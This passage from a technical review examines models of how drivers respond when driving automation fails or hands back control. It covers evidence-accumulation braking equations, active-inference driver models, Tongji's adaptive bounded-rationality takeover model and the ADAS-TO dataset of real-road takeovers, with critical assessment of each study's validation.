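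Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested this by publishing the equation's predictions before fitting it to their own drivers. They used the gain of 2.7 from the five earlier experiments, in which a total of 132 people had faced a braking vehicle. The equation correctly predicted faster responses to harder braking and slower responses with ACC. But the predicted times were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too long, which is enough to determine whether a simulated driver crashes.

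The researchers suspect that surprise explains the difference. They had chosen the earlier experiments because the emergency was unexpected, whereas their own drivers saw the van brake repeatedly. If surprise is the reason, the low gain may better describe how drivers respond to a real failure on the road, and the refitted gain may be too optimistic.

The platooning study needed yet another set of values. To compare the sets, take the same emergency each time, with a van 2.5 seconds ahead at 100 km/h that brakes at 3.5 m/s², a driver who expects a steady gap, and no noise:

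| Data behind the values | $k$ | $m$ | Brake reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five earlier experiments, manual driving | 2.7 | 0 | 3.5 s |
| Bianchi Piccinini, ordinary cruise control | 4.8 | 0.025 | 2.8 s |
| Bianchi Piccinini, ACC failures, lower gain | 1.6 | 0.025 | 4.5 s |
| McDonald, platooning | 7.7 | −0.3 | 1.6 s |

So the same equation gives anything from 1.6 to 4.5 seconds, depending on which drivers the values were fitted to. The platooning values are also odd, because with $m=-0.3$ evidence builds up even when there is no looming, and a driver would brake after 3.3 seconds for no visible reason. The researchers searched for gains only up to 8, so the gain of 7.7 was near the top of that range.

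McDonald and colleagues report that the accumulation model matched the platooning drivers' braking times more closely than a log-normal curve did. This is weak evidence that the model would predict braking in new emergencies, because they chose its parameters to match the same braking times. Their test of steering was better because they fitted and tested the models on different drives. For half of the drivers, they fitted the models to the urgent drive and tested them on the less urgent one, and for the other half they did the reverse. A model in which the driver makes a quick turn of the wheel, scaled to the looming, explained 77% of the variation in avoidance steering on the test drive, compared with 69% for a model of continuous steering corrections. Both models needed parameters fitted to each driver.

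The strongest evidence for the mechanism is still that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues predicted average responses to ACC failures from data on ordinary cruise control, without refitting any parameters. But the drivers, the simulator and the braking van were the same in both drives. The evidence therefore supports using the equation to predict how a change in urgency or in the automation will affect a known group of drivers, but not using a gain from one experiment to predict how many seconds other people will need. The gain, and probably $m$ and the noise, have to be refitted whenever the drivers' level of surprise changes, which is hard to do for real silent failures because they are rare.

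A fairer comparison, which none of these studies made, would be to fit the mechanistic model and a flexible curve to data from the same moderate emergencies, then test both on severe emergencies with different drivers.

### Active inference and the choice of what to do

The braking equation predicts when a driver will act but not whether the driver will brake or steer. Markkula, Romano and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to model both in *Models of Human Decision-Making as Tools for Estimating and Optimizing Impacts*. They linked several accumulators, each for one judgement, such as "my braking is solving the conflict" or "it is safe to change lanes", so that one judgement could strengthen or block another. They tuned the model by hand to reproduce general patterns from published experiments and left proper validation for later.

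Active inference, a broader theory from neuroscience, treats people as acting to avoid surprise, meaning outcomes they neither expect nor want. A simulated driver predicts how each possible plan would turn out and picks the one with the lowest "expected free energy". This score is low for plans that should lead to outcomes the driver prefers, such as staying in lane and not crashing, and for plans that should reduce uncertainty, such as checking a mirror.

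*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) combined this with evidence accumulation. The simulated driver keeps to the current plan until accumulated surprise reaches a threshold, then makes a new one. In one simulation, a car ahead brakes, and the driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive it, 0.6 to decide on a new plan and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake. Adding these steps fixes a flaw in the simple equation, which predicts that a driver with $k=2.7$ who is one second from impact would brake after 0.3 seconds, faster than a person can react.

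The simulated driver in this model also has expectations, but about other road users. It assumes that they will follow the rules, and drops this assumption for a vehicle that starts to break them. This helps explain why most participants crashed in a Leeds simulator study when an oncoming car drifted straight at them. The simulated driver crashed in 82% of runs. It could not tell where the other car would go, thought it would probably return to its lane, and did not find a good escape in time. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52% of runs, so limited thinking time was part of the cause.

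The researchers set the parameters by hand to match two kinds of emergency, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car. They then applied the same values to a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path at a junction, and compared the results with 52 Canadian drivers' first responses. They report that the model closely matched when the drivers responded and which manoeuvre they chose. This is better evidence for extrapolation than any of the braking studies, because the place, the people and the type of emergency were all new.

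The researchers still programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each scenario, and a designer who wanted to simulate an unforeseen emergency would not know which rules to include. The model also steered at least half a second later than people did when the oncoming car only partly entered their lane, possibly because drivers differ in how readily they swerve.

All of these drivers were already in control of the car, so the model does not yet cover what happens when automation fails. For that, the simulated driver would also need expectations about the car's software, as in the looming prediction model. Researchers have begun to do this. *Enhancing automated vehicle safety through testing with realistic driver models*, a project page from the American university research centre Safe-D, lists a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues that applies active inference to automation failures.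 *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) adds signals for how pleasant and how arousing a situation is. A model with both these signals and expectations about the software could represent a driver who trusts the automation and has also become less alert. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

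## The Tongji model that adapts to the driver during a takeover

The braking equation needed a new gain for each group of drivers, and a car cannot run an experiment to find its driver's gain before handing over control. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, published in 2026 by Jian Sun and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai, presents a model that estimates such values during the takeover. The model infers a driver's current limits from the last half second of driving, then simulates the next three seconds to check for a collision.

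The model starts only after the driver has pressed the brake and the automation has switched off, so it cannot help a car decide whether to request a takeover. It could help the car then decide whether to leave the driver alone, give a warning or correct what the driver is doing. The Berkeley controller made a similar decision using records of past driving.

### Three limits on a rational driver

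Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making that fits the information and computing capacity people actually have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The simulated driver in the Tongji model tries to choose the best action, but judges distances imprecisely, dislikes fast-approaching objects and acts late. The first two limits had already appeared in models of pedestrians, including the one in Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues' *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024).

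**Noisy distance perception.** If another vehicle is at distance $r$, the simulated driver perceives

$$\tilde r=r+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\bigl(0,\sigma(r)^2\bigr),\qquad \sigma(r)=\min\!\left(\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+(kr)^2},\ \sigma_{\max}\right)$$

The error $\varepsilon$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance, from $\sigma_0$ (0 to 1 m) at very close range to a maximum of $\sigma_{\max}$ (up to 5 m) at 150 m. These two values determine the slope $k$. With $\sigma_0=0.5$ m and $\sigma_{\max}=5$ m, for example, the typical error at 30 m is 1.1 m. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, then smooths the driver's successive estimates.

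**Aversion to looming.** The simulated driver pays a penalty whenever the gap ahead is closing:

$$R_{\text{looming}}=-c\,\tanh(\text{looming})$$

The function tanh is close to its input when looming is small, and it never exceeds 1. The weight $c$, from 0 to 10, sets how much the driver dislikes looming. Suppose the driver is doing 100 km/h, 20 m behind a car doing 80 km/h, so looming is 0.28 per second. The penalty for each tenth of a second is 0.27 if $c=1$ and 2.7 if $c=10$. Continuing at 100 km/h in the middle of the lane earns a reward of 1.1 over the same time, so only the driver with $c=10$ has a strong reason to brake early.

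**Delayed action.** The car carries out each steering or pedal command $d$ time steps after the driver chooses it:

$$a^{\text{executed}}_t=a_{t-d\,\Delta t},\qquad \Delta t=0.1\ \text{s}$$

The delay $d$ ranges from 0 to 20 steps (two seconds). With the longest delay, a car at 100 km/h travels 56 m before the command takes effect.

### One driving policy for many kinds of driver

The model also needs a policy, a rule that turns what the driver perceives into steering and pedal commands. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the policy using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The network earns 100 points for reaching the destination. If the car crashes or leaves the road, the network loses 8 points and the run ends. It also earns small rewards for making progress and staying near the target speed, and receives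 the looming penalty described above.

A network trained for one set of limits would normally need retraining for another, which is too slow during a takeover. *Speeding up Inference with User Simulators through Policy Modulation* (2022) had introduced a way to train a single policy that adapts immediately to new values. The Tongji network similarly takes the four values $\sigma_0$, $\sigma_{\max}$, $c$ and $d$ as inputs, along with 275 numbers describing the car and its surroundings.

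The network trained on computer-generated straight motorways. It drove the first 50 million steps without the limits and another 50 million with them, while the program chose new random values for the limits every half second. Each stage amounts to about 58 days of driving.

Unlike classifiers trained offline, such as DeepTake, the Tongji network can simulate a driver who acts two seconds late without a recorded example of one. But its behaviour depends on rewards the researchers chose, and real drivers may weigh progress against danger differently.

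### From half a second of driving to a collision warning

To estimate a particular driver's limits, the model uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and gradually favours those that best explain the observations. Each of its 20 "particles" is one guess at the four values. At every time step, the model does the following:

1. It changes each guess slightly at random, because the driver's limits may be changing.
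2. For each guess, it returns to the car's state half a second ago and simulates the driving up to the present.
3. It compares each simulated path with what the car actually did and gives more weight to the guesses that came closer. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies the good ones and drops the poor ones.
4. It takes the weighted average of the guesses, simulates the next three seconds with those values and flags a collision if one occurs.

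The weight $w$ of a guess $\theta$ changes according to

$$\log w_{\text{new}}=\log w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\log p(y_s\mid\theta)$$

where $y_1$ to $y_5$ are the car's five recorded states in the half-second window and $p(y_s\mid\theta)$ is higher when the simulation comes closer to the record. The model then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Successive windows overlap, so each moment appears in five of them, and dividing by five avoids counting it five times.

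Suppose there are only two guesses, $c=2$ and $c=8$, with equal weights (the numbers are invented). The first gives speeds that are 0.2 m/s off at every step and the second gives speeds that are 1.0 m/s off. If the model expects errors of about 0.5 m/s, the weights become 0.87 and 0.13, and the new estimate of $c$ is

$$0.87\times 2+0.13\times 8\approx 2.8$$

All this takes a lot of computing. Each update simulates 20 half-second paths and one three-second path, a total of 13 seconds of driving. A car that updated ten times a second would have to simulate 130 seconds of driving every second, although it could run the 20 shorter paths in parallel.

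Half a second may also be too short to identify a slow driver. If the true delay is one second, everything the driver did in the window reflects decisions made before it began. Those actions are then weak evidence of how the driver is judging the traffic now, and a delay of 1.0 seconds could look much like one of 1.5. Twenty guesses are also a small sample of the possible combinations of four values.

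One could test whether the method can identify these values by simulating a driver with known limits and checking whether the filter recovers them. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) did this in *More Than Irrational* for a similar filter that estimates how quickly a person's memory decays. Their simulated people had to remember an object while walking through a maze, and the filter recovered the true values from fewer than 100 steps. Sun and colleagues report no such test, so their model may predict a driver's path well but attribute it to the wrong limit. Slow acceleration, for instance, could come from a long delay, poor judgement of distance or deliberate caution.

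### 1,312 takeovers at a work zone

Sun and colleagues tested the model on recordings of 41 people from a local university, aged 20 to 35 (average 23). They sat in the cockpit of a real BYD car surrounded by a projected road. The car drove itself at 100 km/h in the leftmost of four lanes until it approached a work zone blocking that lane. Participants had to take over by braking, then move into traffic travelling at 80 km/h, with a car every 39 to 50 m.

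Each participant did 32 takeovers, for a total of 1,312. The request to take over came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before the work zone, while the participant was watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book. The request took eight forms, from a quiet beep to a loud one with a banner and an explanation of the danger.

In one crash that the researchers describe in detail, the driver braked about a second after an eight-second request, 190 m before the work zone, and later began to change lanes. A car coming from behind in the next lane hit the driver's car 9.4 seconds after the takeover. The driver had averaged about 56 km/h since taking over, well below the speed of the traffic in that lane.

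The model first predicted a crash 2.6 seconds before impact, 0.8 seconds earlier than a version without the limits. By then, its three-second forecasts of the car's position were typically off by less than 3 m. That is good for a forecast of human driving, but an error of 3 m can still make the model predict a crash when the car would narrowly avoid one.

### What the warning test measured

For the main test, Sun and colleagues randomly picked 200 takeovers that had ended in a collision. They compared the model with two others. The non-adaptive policy had no limits and approximated an ideal driver, while the constant-velocity rule assumed that every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction. The table gives the share of collisions for which the first warning came at least a certain time before impact:

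| Model | At least 0.5 s before | At least 1 s before | At least 2 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive model | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Non-adaptive policy | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Constant velocity | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

These differences are large, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from adapting to the driver. The non-adaptive policy simulates someone who reacts immediately and judges distances accurately, so it predicts that many crashes are still avoidable. The adaptive model adds limits on reaction time and distance judgment, and also updates those limits to match the driver. A third version with the same limits fixed at typical values would separate the effect of adding them from the effect of updating them.

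A bigger problem is that every takeover in the test ended in a crash. A program that always predicted a collision would have scored 100% in every column, and Sun and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. They could have measured one on the roughly 960 takeovers without a collision, although they say they tested only 200 collisions because of the heavy computation involved.

The scoring also credits some wrong predictions. The model predicts three seconds ahead, so a warning six seconds before impact puts the crash too early. The published rule still counts that warning as a success in all three columns.

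This matters because the model makes many predictions. In the 9.4-second example, it makes about 90 before the last half second. An alarm that went off at random in 2.5% of predictions would have a 90% chance of sounding at least half a second before impact, and an 85% chance of sounding at least two seconds before. That would match the adaptive model's result in the first column and beat its result in the last. The Tongji model is probably much better than a random alarm, since in the detailed example it gave no warning for 6.8 seconds and then correctly predicted where the crash would happen. But one example isn't enough to show how often it raises false alarms.

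### Most alarms about rare hazards are false

The 200 collisions were 57.3% of the experiment's total, which implies about 349 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or 27%. That rate is far higher than in ordinary driving and high even for a simulator, at nearly six times the rate in Gold's data. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction*, reported 29 collisions in 294 takeovers, or 10%, even though they deliberately gave drivers as little as three seconds to avoid a braking car. The Tongji drivers had to move into a stream of slower cars. Real drivers often make room, so if the simulated cars did not, some of these crashes would not have happened on a real road.

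The frequency of hazards largely determines whether a driver can believe an alarm. Suppose that one takeover in 1,000 is hazardous, that the model detects 89.5% of hazardous takeovers and that it also raises an alarm in 5% of safe ones. The 5% is an assumption. The share of alarms that are correct is then

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.895}{0.001\times 0.895+0.999\times 0.05}\approx 1.8\%$$

In 100,000 takeovers, the car would give about 90 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones. Even if it detected every hazard, just under 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%, or about one false alarm per 1,100 safe takeovers.

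*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, by Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), identified this problem when car makers were first considering collision warnings. They showed that collisions are so rare that most warnings would be false, even from a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate, and warned that drivers dislike false alarms.

Real takeovers are usually calm. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAS-TO*, collected 15,659 of them from Level 2 driving on real roads and classified 285 (1.8%) as safety-critical because the car ahead was less than three seconds from a collision or less than 0.8 seconds in front. Most such situations do not end in a crash, so the share of takeovers that do must be much lower. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as above, the setting makes an enormous difference:

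| Where the frequency of hazards comes from | Hazardous takeovers | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tongji simulator, collisions | 27% | 87% |
| Goodridge's simulator, collisions | 9.9% | 66% |
| Wang's real-road data, small safety margins | 1.8% | 25% |
| Invented example | 0.1% | 1.8% |

So an alarm that seemed reliable in Tongji's tests could be wrong almost every time it sounds on the road. Training on data with too many crashes can cause a related error. Goodridge and colleagues found that models fitted to artificially balanced data, including data balanced with SMOTE, overestimated the probability of a collision.

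An alarm that is correct 1.8% of the time can still be useful if acting on it does little harm. On the earlier scale, where a crash counts as 100 units of harm, an action that always prevented the crash would be worthwhile if it did less than 1.8 units of harm each time. Preparing the brakes to respond faster probably meets that standard, but braking hard in busy traffic probably does not, because the car behind may hit a driver who was in no danger.

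Sun and colleagues suggest that the car respond to whichever of the driver's limits seems to be causing the danger. If the driver's distance judgement is getting worse, the car could remove unnecessary information from its displays and recommend larger gaps. If the driver is acting later, it could prepare the brakes, restrict the accelerator or keep the automation on briefly. They have not yet tested whether any of these responses helps.

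### Comparing the inferred limits with eye movements

To see whether the inferred limits reflect something real about the driver, the researchers compared them with eye-tracking data. They identified periods when an estimated value was in its highest 10% for that session and checked whether each overlapped with a period of unusual eye movements.

For noisy distance perception, the driver's gaze counted as unusual if it was very scattered or very concentrated, or if it did not stay still for long. On average, more than 75% of the periods with high estimated noise overlapped with unusual gaze. For looming aversion, the researchers looked for rapid eye movements and sudden changes in pupil size, and the average overlap was about 66%.

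This evidence is weaker than it seems, because any overlap counted and the researchers do not report how much would occur by chance. Their rule for scattered or concentrated gaze by itself marks 35% of the recording as unusual, by definition. If unusual gaze came in evenly spaced one-second periods that filled 35% of the time, and each period of high estimated noise also lasted one second, a high-noise period placed at random would overlap with unusual gaze 70% of the time.

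The looming result may be more informative. If its two signs were independent and the pupil changes were roughly normally distributed, the signs would mark only about 22% of the recording. By the same calculation, the overlap expected by chance would be 44%. The researchers could settle the question by shifting each eye recording by a random amount of time and remeasuring the overlap.

Many periods of unusual eye movements in the comparison did not coincide with a high estimate (about half for distance perception and 40% for looming). Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that processes the model leaves out also affect drivers.

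### Behaviour the four values cannot describe

The model does not include drivers overlooking a vehicle. The simulated driver may misjudge the distance to a nearby car by a few metres but always knows that the car is there. A real driver who does not check the mirror has no estimate of the distance. The driver in the crash described above may have overlooked a vehicle in this way, though the model represented the crash as increasingly noisy perception and longer delays.

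The looming term would not help much with a car approaching from behind, because it responds to what is ahead. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), removing looming from a simulated driver made its braking times less realistic when the car in front slowed down, but made little difference in two other emergencies where the important movement was sideways.

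The model could also struggle with someone who takes over and then does nothing for five seconds, since its longest delay is two seconds. It cannot represent a driver who brakes by accident or thinks the automation is still steering. For such a driver, the particle filter would select the least bad of its estimates. The car could detect that none of them fitted well and switch to a more cautious rule, but Sun and colleagues do not describe such a check.

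The researchers acknowledge that they tested one type of emergency in a simulator, and that the length of the window and the filter's other settings need more study. They plan to test more varied situations and drivers, and to check whether the warnings work equally well for different groups. Their participants, like Gold's, faced the same kind of emergency repeatedly. They had also slept normally and avoided alcohol for a day.

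## ADAS-TO: 16,446 takeovers recorded on real roads

The Tongji drivers met the same simulated work zone 32 times, always after a takeover request. On real roads, people take over in many different situations, usually without a request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO (short for "advanced driver-assistance systems" and "takeover"), a dataset of 16,446 takeovers in ordinary traffic by 364 drivers in 99 car models. This is the November 2026 version, which enlarges a release from March. In the March release, 1.8% of takeovers were safety-critical.

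The recordings come from openpilot, open-source Level 2 software made by comma.ai. It runs on a device behind the windscreen that films the road and reads the car's internal data network. Openpilot drives the car in about a third of the clips, while in the rest the manufacturer's own system drives and the device only records. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and is centred on the moment the automation switches off. It contains the video, the car's speed, the driver's steering and pedal inputs, and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead.

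### Takeovers without a request

comma.ai's *Limitations* page lists stationary vehicles, close cut-ins, abrupt braking and stop lights among the things openpilot may not handle. The software cannot alert the driver to something it has not detected, so the driver acts before any alert. According to the company's *Safety* page, pressing the brake or a cancel button must always return control to the driver immediately.

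In the March release, Wang and colleagues found that only 13.7% of takeovers had no steering, brake or accelerator input around the switch-off. Even in some of those, the driver may have pressed cancel, which doesn't show up in pedal or steering data.

A separate study of 47 Subarus points the same way. Perez, Terranova and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, examined 20,043 occasions on which Level 2 automation switched off. In 61% of them the car had given no warning in the previous five seconds, and in 11% it had asked the driver to intervene. (Most of the remainder had no warning data.)

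Simulator studies measure takeover time from the request to take over. Without a request, that time can't be measured, so Wang and Zhou measure everything from the moment the automation switches off.

### Which takeovers they kept

Most of the 16,446 takeovers had nothing to do with danger. Drivers switched the automation off, or overrode it, because they wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Those manoeuvres involve braking and steering of their own, which would swamp any pattern in how people respond to traffic. Software flagged the likely manoeuvres, and reviewers then watched the videos and sorted the clips:

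| What was happening | Clips |
|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following a vehicle | 6,329 |
| Turning | 4,192 |
| Stopping for a light, sign or similar control | 3,090 |
| Changing lanes or merging | 2,581 |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 |

The analysis uses 6,206 takeovers from the first group, all of which a reviewer had confirmed by hand. The sorting is fairly rough. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time. The published Cohen's kappa of 0.53 implies that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement.

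The filter also removes some of the events that matter most for safety. Reviewers excluded lane shifts at work zones and scenes they found unusual. A takeover in which the driver swerved into the next lane to avoid a stopped car could easily have been classified as a lane change and excluded too. The 6,206 takeovers are therefore better evidence about braking behind other vehicles than about unusual situations.

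### When drivers acted

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake commonly switches the automation off, so the pedal signal comes first. Wang and Zhou say the order reflects the system's switch-off rules as well as the driver's actions.

A lead of 0.08 seconds is also close to the limit of the recordings' time resolution, since 62% of clips in the March release stored their signals only ten times a second. The result shows that drivers often begin to intervene while the automation is still recorded as on, so treating the switch-off as the start of the driver's response can place that start too late. The result does not show when the driver noticed the problem.

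### The gap often keeps closing after the takeover

A driver who has taken over still has to slow the car down. Among 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the switch-off, 78.5% reached a lower minimum TTC in the next five seconds than in the previous five. In takeovers with braking, the average TTC curve bottomed out about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. (That is the low point of an average curve, so it is not a typical driver's reaction time.)

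Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these 2,031 conflicts were over within 2.1 seconds, meaning that the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or TTC had returned to its earlier level. About a quarter lasted more than five seconds. The estimate assumes that the 772 cases in which the recorder lost the vehicle ahead would have turned out like the others.

TTC can go on falling even when the driver is braking hard enough. Let $s$ be the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ the amount by which the driver's car is slowing faster than the one ahead. Then

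$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt}=-1+\frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

so TTC starts to rise only when $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$. For a 40 m gap closing at 5 m/s, that is 0.625 m/s². But a steady $b$ of just over half as much, $c^2/2s$ or 0.31 m/s², is enough to avoid a collision. A driver who held $b$ at 0.5 m/s² would stop closing after ten seconds with 15 m to spare, although TTC would be falling at first. A car that treated every falling TTC as a failed takeover would therefore interfere with drivers who were coping. Wang and Zhou likewise warn against using the 1.2 seconds as a waiting period or a trigger for emergency braking.

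The 78.5% does not show that taking over made things worse, because it covers only cases selected because the gap was already shrinking, and in such cases TTC tends to fall until the braking takes effect. Across all 3,827 takeovers with a TTC on both sides of the switch-off, the share was 62.5%, which implies only about 44% among those where the gap was not shrinking at the switch-off. The dataset also does not show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. Still, a safety assessment that stops at the switch-off will often miss the moment when TTC is lowest.

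### A braking law from 1961

To describe how drivers braked after taking over, Wang and Zhou used the Gazis-Herman-Rothery (GHR) law, which three researchers at General Motors published in 1961. *Transportation Planning and Traffic Flow Models* sums up the idea behind this type of law as "response = sensitivity × stimulus". The stimulus is the difference in speed between the two vehicles, and the sensitivity depends on the driver's speed and the gap:

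$$a=\gamma\,v^m\times\frac{v_L-v}{s^l}$$

Here $a$ is the driver's acceleration (negative for braking), $v$ the driver's speed, $v_L$ the speed of the vehicle ahead and $s$ the gap, all in metres and seconds. The response is delayed, so the fraction uses the speed difference and gap from a moment earlier. The fitted values are $\gamma=3.21$, $m=0.74$, $l=1.22$ and a delay of 0.34 seconds. The delay includes lags in the car and in the signal processing, so it is not a human reaction time.

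Take a car travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind a vehicle doing 25 m/s, and ignore the short delay:

$$a=3.21\times 30^{0.74}\times\frac{25-30}{40^{1.22}}=3.21\times 12.4\times\frac{-5}{90.1}\approx -2.2\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The law predicts braking at about 2.2 m/s². This is roughly seven times the minimum needed to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead holds its speed, evidently because drivers like to keep a safety margin.

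While the gap is closing, we can rewrite the law in terms of looming, the closing speed divided by the gap:

$$\text{braking}=3.21\times v^{0.74}\times s^{-0.22}\times\text{looming}$$

Doubling the looming doubles the braking if the speed and gap stay the same. The other two terms adjust it:

| Speed | Gap | Closing speed | Looming | Predicted braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 40 m | 5 m/s | 0.125 per second | 2.2 m/s² |
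| 30 m/s | 40 m | 10 m/s | 0.25 per second | 4.4 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 40 m | 5 m/s | 0.125 per second | 1.3 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 20 m | 2.5 m/s | 0.125 per second | 2.6 m/s² |

Unlike the accumulation models of braking, the GHR law has no threshold, so it predicts how hard a driver brakes but not when the driver decides to start. It also predicts zero acceleration at any gap when both vehicles travel at the same speed, so a simulated driver 5 m behind a lorry at 30 m/s would not drop back.

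### How well the law fits, and whom

Wang and Zhou fitted the law to 822 takeovers in which the driver kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds, and tested it on drivers left out of the fitting. Starting from the real speed and gap at the switch-off, they simulated the next five seconds and compared the simulated gap with the real one. The median error was 1.34 m when they supplied the true motion of the vehicle ahead, and 1.84 m when they predicted that motion by assuming constant acceleration.

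The larger error would apply to a system that decides whether to help a driver, because it would have no data on what the vehicle ahead will do next. A median error under two metres is still good for predicting five seconds of human driving. But half of the takeovers had errors above the median, and designers of a safety system need to know how large those errors get. Requiring drivers to keep following the same vehicle may also have made the test easier by excluding cases in which someone swerved or the vehicle ahead turned off.

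The GHR law did no better than the intelligent driver model, a newer rule based on a preferred speed and following distance. The intelligent driver model's median errors were 1.35 m and 1.84 m. Wang and Zhou chose GHR because it models braking as a response to looming.

One set of four values describes an average response, and individual drivers can differ greatly from it. *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) fitted the same law separately to 42 people driving normally. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from −0.05 to 1.31 for the speed exponent $m$ and from 0.72 to 2.53 for the gap exponent $l$. Some of that spread comes from the fitting, since different combinations of values can produce similar driving.

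In the Shanghai study, using another driver's values in the intelligent driver model raised the error in the gap from 19% to 31%. The GHR law fitted worst of the study's five models and produced 40 simulated collisions in validation, in ordinary traffic where no real driver had crashed. Wang and Zhou's values may work better for the few seconds after a takeover, but the law needs checking before anyone uses it to judge whether a real driver is safe.

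### Excess looming

Wang and Zhou then applied the law to the automation's driving before the takeover to find out whether drivers step in when the car approaches another vehicle in a way a human driver would not.

At each moment they go back one second and start a simulated driver with the real speed, gap and acceleration. This driver brakes according to the GHR law while the vehicle ahead moves as it actually did. After one second, they compare the looming in the real car with the looming in the simulation:

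$$\text{excess looming}=\max(0,\ \text{actual looming}-\text{simulated looming})$$

If the automation holds 30 m/s in the worked example, the gap after one second is 35 m and still closing at 5 m/s, so looming is 0.143 per second. If the simulated driver has cut the closing speed to 3.5 m/s by then, at a gap of 35.6 m, looming in the simulation is 0.098 per second. The excess of 0.045 per second is very high compared with the main sample, where the median was 0.0036 and only a tenth of values were above 0.0146.

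That sample contains 1,887 episodes in which a car under automation began closing on another vehicle. In 308 of them, a switch-off followed within three seconds. Each increase of 0.01 per second in excess looming went with about 20% higher odds of a switch-off in the next quarter of a second, after allowing for speed, closing speed and looming itself. Overall, 1.8% of the quarter-second intervals ended in a switch-off, and 20% higher odds would raise that to about 2.2%. The link remained when Wang and Zhou left out the five drivers with the most data, and when they counted from the first pedal input instead of the switch-off.

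Excess looming is much less useful for prediction than this suggests. On the standard measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Gold also used for the crash equation, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Adding excess looming raised the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. The model would correctly rank nine more of every 1,000 pairs of intervals in which one ended in a switch-off and the other did not.

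Other braking laws gave similar gains, and a flexible machine-learning model with one second of speed and distance history did about as well without any simulated driver. Excess looming is useful mainly because people can understand it. An engineer can tell from a high value that the automation was braking later than most drivers would.

The full model is weak as an alarm. With a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of the episodes without a takeover, it detected 148 of the 308 switch-offs (48%), but only 90 (29%) at least a second ahead. Wang and Zhou sampled these episodes from longer drives, so the 5% can't be converted into false alarms per hour.

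The model predicts when drivers do take over, which is not the same as when they should. A car might use these predictions to warn a driver who has done nothing in a situation where most people would have braked. That would require far better discrimination than 0.765, and a test on drivers who were not paying attention.

### Would a view of the driver help?

ADAS-TO has no camera facing the driver, so it cannot show whether someone who took over late was looking at a phone or had been watching the road the whole time. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a companion dataset from the same group, does include cabin video. It covers 205 hours of driving by 173 people and was used to test how well various programs predict a takeover up to three seconds ahead.

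The results depend almost entirely on whether the program receives the driver's pedal and steering signals. Performance is measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores about the same as the share of positive examples. With these signals, a decision-tree program scored 0.478, against 0.120 for guessing. Without them, and with the recording cut off at least a second before the driver acted, it scored 0.056, against 0.035 for guessing. Adding video features raised the score only to 0.070. At one false alarm per hour, the programs caught at most 2% of takeovers before the driver had begun to act.

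So most of the apparent prediction in this dataset is early detection of a driver who is already braking. One likely reason is that BATON includes turns, lane changes and stops, which depend on where the driver wants to go. Cabin video might predict takeovers better if the task were limited to hazards. Wang and colleagues suggest richer measurements, such as eye tracking or physiological signals, although DeepTake and the Michigan study used both in simulators and still left much unexplained.

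### The 749 safety-critical cases

To study the most dangerous takeovers, Wang and Zhou screened 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 m/s for any of nine signs of trouble, such as a TTC below two seconds, braking harder than 5 m/s² or a car more than 0.85 m from the centre of its lane. Reviewers then labelled 749 cases. This was a separate selection from the 6,206 takeovers. Four of the nine signs are defined as the most extreme 2% of values, so the 749 cases can't be used to estimate how often assisted driving becomes dangerous.

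A case could have several labels. The most common was rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, with 323 cases (43%), followed by sharp curves with 122, a large or very close vehicle alongside with 107, and sudden cut-ins with 82. In 40% of the rapid-closing cases, time to collision (TTC) fell below two seconds after the takeover.

In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, a reviewer could see the vehicle ahead in the video, but the recorded data had it missing, late or in the wrong place. The recordings do not show whether the automation failed to detect the vehicle, which would make these the most serious kind of silent failure. The log does not include the internal data that a manufacturer's system uses to choose which vehicle to follow, so that system may have detected a vehicle that the recorder missed.

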